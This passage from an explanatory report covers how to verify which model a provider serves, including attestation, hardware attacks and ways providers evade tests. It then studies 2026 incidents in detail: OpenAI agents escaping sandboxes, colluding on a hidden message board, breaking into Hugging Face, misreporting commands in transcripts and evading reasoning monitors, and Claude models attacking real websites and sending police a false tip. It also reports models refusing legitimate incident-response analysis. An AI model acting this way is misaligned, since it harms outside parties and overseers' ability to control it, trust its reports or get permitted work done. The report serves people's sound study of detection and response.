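A provider that cooperates can make checking much more precise by sharing the random seed, the starting number from which its software generates all its random choices. In a common method, the software adds a random number to each possible token's score and picks the highest total. A verifier with the same model and seed can repeat the calculation. Karvonen and colleagues measure any disagreement as

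difference = (ℓ*ᵥ* + *T* · *gᵥ*) − (ℓ*ₚ* + *T* · *gₚ*)

where *v* is the verifier's token, *p* is the provider's token, ℓ is the model's score for a token, *T* is the temperature and *g* is the random number. If both choose the same token, the difference is zero.

An honest provider's output won't always match a rerun of the same model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly changes the result, and that order depends on the hardware and how busy the server is. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with no random choices, produced 80 different outputs. In their own experiments, though, over 98% of tokens matched. They could detect almost perfectly within 300 tokens that a model had been compressed to 4 bits, but subtler changes usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For one model, allowing for different types of GPU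 made it hard to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

The provider can also send a compact fingerprint of the model's activations. Such a fingerprint has exposed 4-bit compression after two tokens. But it doesn't prove that the model wrote the answer, because a provider could write any text, run the genuine model on it and send a valid fingerprint. This would save the provider no money, since it would still have to run the genuine model.

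A zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a computation was done correctly, gives the strongest guarantee without special hardware, but it is far too slow for ordinary use. In one system, proving a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters would take about 18 days.

### What attestation leaves open

Like a valid signature, a valid attestation report doesn't show that the software is safe or free of faults. If Anthropic had used attestation and published the measurement of its faulty software, every check would have succeeded while users received Chinese characters. Comparing answers would have been more likely to expose that bug.

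A customer may also verify one machine but send data to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. An attacker could redirect the connection to a compromised machine while the customer checked a report from a genuine one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. It affected systems in use, including Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

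Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker, because a chip could report false measurements. Outsiders have limited ways to check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces the design together from scattered sources, because NVIDIA had published the code of only one component. It offers only informed guesses about some parts it could not test.

### Physical attacks and the makers' replies

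In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on trusted hardware, all of which require physical access to a server. All three could expose the secret keys that sign attestation reports, and anyone with such a key can make a false report look genuine. The equipment for one attack cost less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*. That attack affected current Intel and AMD products and undermined NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which depends on them.

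Intel (2025) replied to the first two attacks that its memory encryption was never meant to withstand attackers with physical access, though a stronger mode on newer processors gives some extra protection against one of the attacks. Intel repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025) after the third attack. AMD also called physical attacks out of scope in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and planned no fix.

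Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what this hardware is supposed to protect against. The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts the cloud company and worries only about remote intruders. But a customer who uses attestation because they don't trust the provider must assume that the provider can open its own servers. Intel advises customers to find out how well a server is physically protected, and owners can use certificates to show which machines are theirs. Apple's record of every machine in Google's data centres helps, but Apple still relies on the people who guard the buildings.

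Researchers have continued to find weaknesses. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) described another physical attack, published in September. In November, The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reported two more attacks on AMD's protected machines, one of which lets attackers forge attestation reports. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, counted more than 200 vulnerabilities that Intel and AMD disclosed that month, including critical ones in Intel's TDX software. Some had no fix yet.

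### Changes that test prompts miss

Tests of a model's answers don't depend on the chip maker, but they can miss rare behaviour. If one request in 100,000 contains the trigger for a backdoor, a test with 250 ordinary requests has a 0.25% chance of including it. Attestation would be more likely to detect the backdoor if someone added it after the publisher had measured the weights.

Small amounts of substitution are also hard to detect. When a substitute model produced 5% of the answers, *API-TAIL*'s detection rate with 200 requests ranged from 0% to 96%, depending on the substitute and the settings. At 1%, only about two of the 200 answers would come from the substitute.

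A dishonest provider can also try to evade the test. The paper on the rank-based test cites work showing that providers can escape detection by replacing answers at random or by treating known test prompts differently. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites another study that trained a weaker model to imitate the answers that identify a stronger one. The developer of an email assistant can make a test harder to recognise by writing prompts that resemble ordinary user requests and sending them from the usual account over several weeks.

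## What the incidents of 2026 showed about detection and response

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it in time. Security teams therefore measure two intervals:

time to detection = moment the responsible people notice − moment the harmful activity begins

time to response = moment they stop it − moment they notice

Suppose an email assistant starts forwarding bank statements to a stranger at 9:00, one a minute. An alert reaches the administrator at 9:04, and she shuts the assistant down at 10:30. Detection took 4 minutes and response took 86. A quicker shutdown could have kept up to 86 statements from being sent, compared with at most 4 for a better detector.

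OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face published enough detail about several incidents in 2026 to tell whether harm went unseen, people saw it and let it continue, or people saw it and stopped it. An organisation needs better monitoring if the harm went unseen, and clearer rules about who can stop an agent and when if people saw the harm and let it continue.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The agents ran in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they shared an internal server for installing software packages. They used that server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and some then broke into Hugging Face, the public library of models.

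The independent evaluator METR sent two staff members and a contractor to work at OpenAI for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack, and METR believes they did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the attack or responded to it, so the times given here come mostly from OpenAI and Hugging Face, which both have reputations to protect.

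OpenAI had several early warnings. It says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board on the package server and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents gained administrator access to the server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

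The agents kept the server so busy that it failed late on 4 July. Responders discovered only after the failure, on 5 July, that agents had taken over the server. The takeover had begun almost nine days earlier. Responders took the server offline the same day, rebuilt it, closed the routes the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online.

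This response fixed known faults, but the agents still had the same reason to look for new ones, because many of them had tasks that no model had ever solved. The leaders of incident response also still did not know about the message board, which colleagues had seen in May.

Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Their last action came about 58 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday, after the company's security team had cut off network access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system in which a language model sorts security alerts. Several tools had produced alerts during the attack, but according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of the company's later technical report, the alerts were given too low a priority and nobody connected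 them while the attack was running. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Safeguards on other companies' models then slowed the investigation. Hugging Face wanted a language model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which meant giving it real attack commands. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable models refused much of this work. These refusals were false positives. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days. A company that plans to use AI in incident response can find out beforehand which models will do the work.

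OpenAI's timeline lists no alert between 8 and 19 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July, an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems led responders to files containing Hugging Face credentials. The two companies compared findings on 20 July and connected the activity on OpenAI's systems to the break-in.

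### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic found its most serious cases by searching old records. After the Hugging Face attack became public, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. In the tests, which an outside partner had built, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. In one case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

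Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the company missed a fourth incident. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out some tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these tests in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and found an attack from January that nobody had noticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts in two stages, much as the scanners described earlier combine a check that uses little compute with one that uses more. A simple search for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This result is reassuring but limited evidence, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all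 four about 6% of the time.

In October, Anthropic described less serious behaviour on more ordinary tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the cases into four kinds:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- reaching data that required a token or a fee
- working around limits on a tool that fetches web pages

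Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The harm was small partly by luck, because a convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or drawn suspicion onto an innocent person long before Anthropic withdrew it.

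The tasks in the October report included web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary for software developers. In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic calls this behavior persistence. It thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But it accepts that real users give ambiguous instructions every day, so it also relies on training and classifiers.

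Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures are in place. This prevents such incidents without anyone having to detect them, but Anthropic can no longer use these evaluations to see how Claude behaves on the live web, where customers use it.

### Alerts without action

The table compares five of these cases.

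| Activity | Began | Who noticed, and when | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over OpenAI's package server | 26 June | OpenAI's monitoring tool and on-call staff, 27 June | 5 July, after the server failed |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet again | 8 July | OpenAI's monitoring tool, 19 July | From 19 July |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 13 July |
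| Claude attacks an outside system during a test | January | Anthropic, August | Ended unnoticed |
| Claude sends police a false tip | July | Anthropic, within about two months | Ended unnoticed |

In June, OpenAI's staff saw the activity and let it continue. No one noticed either of Anthropic's cases until it was too late to stop them. Hugging Face saw the break-in and stopped it, but only after agents had copied private data and source code.

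IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises the missed warning signs. That fairly describes June, when the monitoring tool worked and people decided not to act. It explains less about July, when no alert led OpenAI to the agents' internet access for eleven and a half days, so quicker decisions by the responders would not have helped during that time.

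Response was slow on 19 July too. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to interfere with the tool, and a reference monitor is supposed to make such interference impossible.

OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. Staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Meeting those targets on 19 July would have stopped the tests by about 13:00, before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

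The more important change is that an unexplained alert is enough for a pause under the new rule. In June, staff let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. False alarms will now interrupt legitimate research, and frequent ones could lead to alert fatigue.

Anthropic has tried to eliminate the wait for one type of behaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models probing or escaping a test environment, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before the call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Finding any attempts it misses still depends on a later search.

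### When the agent is the source of harm

Most security monitoring is designed to detect intruders, but an agent already has valid credentials. OpenAI had given its agents a shared login to the package server, and they used it to set up the first message board without exploiting any fault. A monitor that checks only whether a login is valid cannot distinguish this from ordinary work, and a shared login makes it hard to tell which agent did what.

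**An agent may keep trying after a refusal.** Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from the attack. Most failed, but the agents tried other approaches until some worked. OpenAI had trained the main model involved to be highly persistent, and found that its agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to reason. Such persistence is a reason to hand a task to a person after repeated refusals, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

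Agents can also pass on what they learn. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping the earlier agents had not removed this material. Responders who treat each agent as a separate incident could miss such connections. They also need to be able to stop every agent working on a task at the same time.

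An agent may also realise that it is being monitored. METR found that the agents did extensive research into altering their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated misreported some commands, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing, and the two findings may concern different records. Either way, the case supports keeping a second record that the agent cannot access.

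A company running an agent can read the agent's reasoning, search its past behaviour and switch it off, none of which it could normally do with an outside attacker. OpenAI had shut down all work with the main model's family by 23 July, except for one little-used version that it found later, and it stopped training the model on 25 July. It also found that the agents described their attempts at deception very openly in their reasoning. OpenAI believes its present system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

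That estimate has two weaknesses. OpenAI made it after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and the alert in June shows that people may be notified and still not stop anything. Later models may also reveal less of what they are doing. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

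### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic holds that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR reviewed this claim in October in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

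Why the risk was low matters because the models keep getting more capable. If monitoring kept it low, a stronger model might remain safe under the same monitoring, at least for a while, but each new model needs a fresh assessment if the risk was low because the models had limited ability. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

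METR also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. It based this partly on examples that the public version leaves out, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are. The attack that went unnoticed from January to August supports the general concern, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic's current monitoring because the company has since added the classifier that blocks escape attempts.

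### What tests without safeguards can show

OpenAI and Anthropic both point out that their models ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Developers turn these off in such tests because they learn little about how well a model can attack if it refuses to try. The incidents may therefore make the products that customers use look more dangerous than they are.

OpenAI built a test of how often agents working on ExploitGym compromise systems they should leave alone. In preliminary experiments, using the instructions and harness of its commercial coding agent cut that rate by more than 99%. OpenAI also replayed the agents' work to the model that reviews risky tool calls in that product. The model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested.

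The conditions were unusual in other ways. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

These differences make the incident a poor guide to how often a commercial agent would do something similar, but the risk is not negligible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, and one agent using it ran code on a Hugging Face server. If a hundredfold reduction applied evenly, it would still leave about seven attackers out of 700. The real effect could be smaller, because agents recruited one another, or larger, because a few agents may not have been enough to start an attack.

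Anthropic's October cases are more informative about everyday use because they arose from ordinary tasks, and some came from the company's own internal work. Customers' agents will also encounter broken websites and tasks they cannot complete as instructed. The cases show what can happen, but Anthropic did not report how many tasks went well, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such incidents occur.

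The evidence about detection applies to other organisations better than the evidence about the models does. OpenAI had turned off safeguards on its models, but the security tools monitoring its network were running and people were on call. Those tools and people's decisions caused the delays, and other organisations could make the same mistakes with safer models.

The delays were probably worse because the agents' job was to hack, which gave responders an innocent explanation when they traced strange network activity to a hacking test. An email assistant that began searching a company's network for weaknesses would clearly be acting outside its ordinary work. A false tip sent through a public web form would be much harder to notice, because many assistants are supposed to fill in forms.
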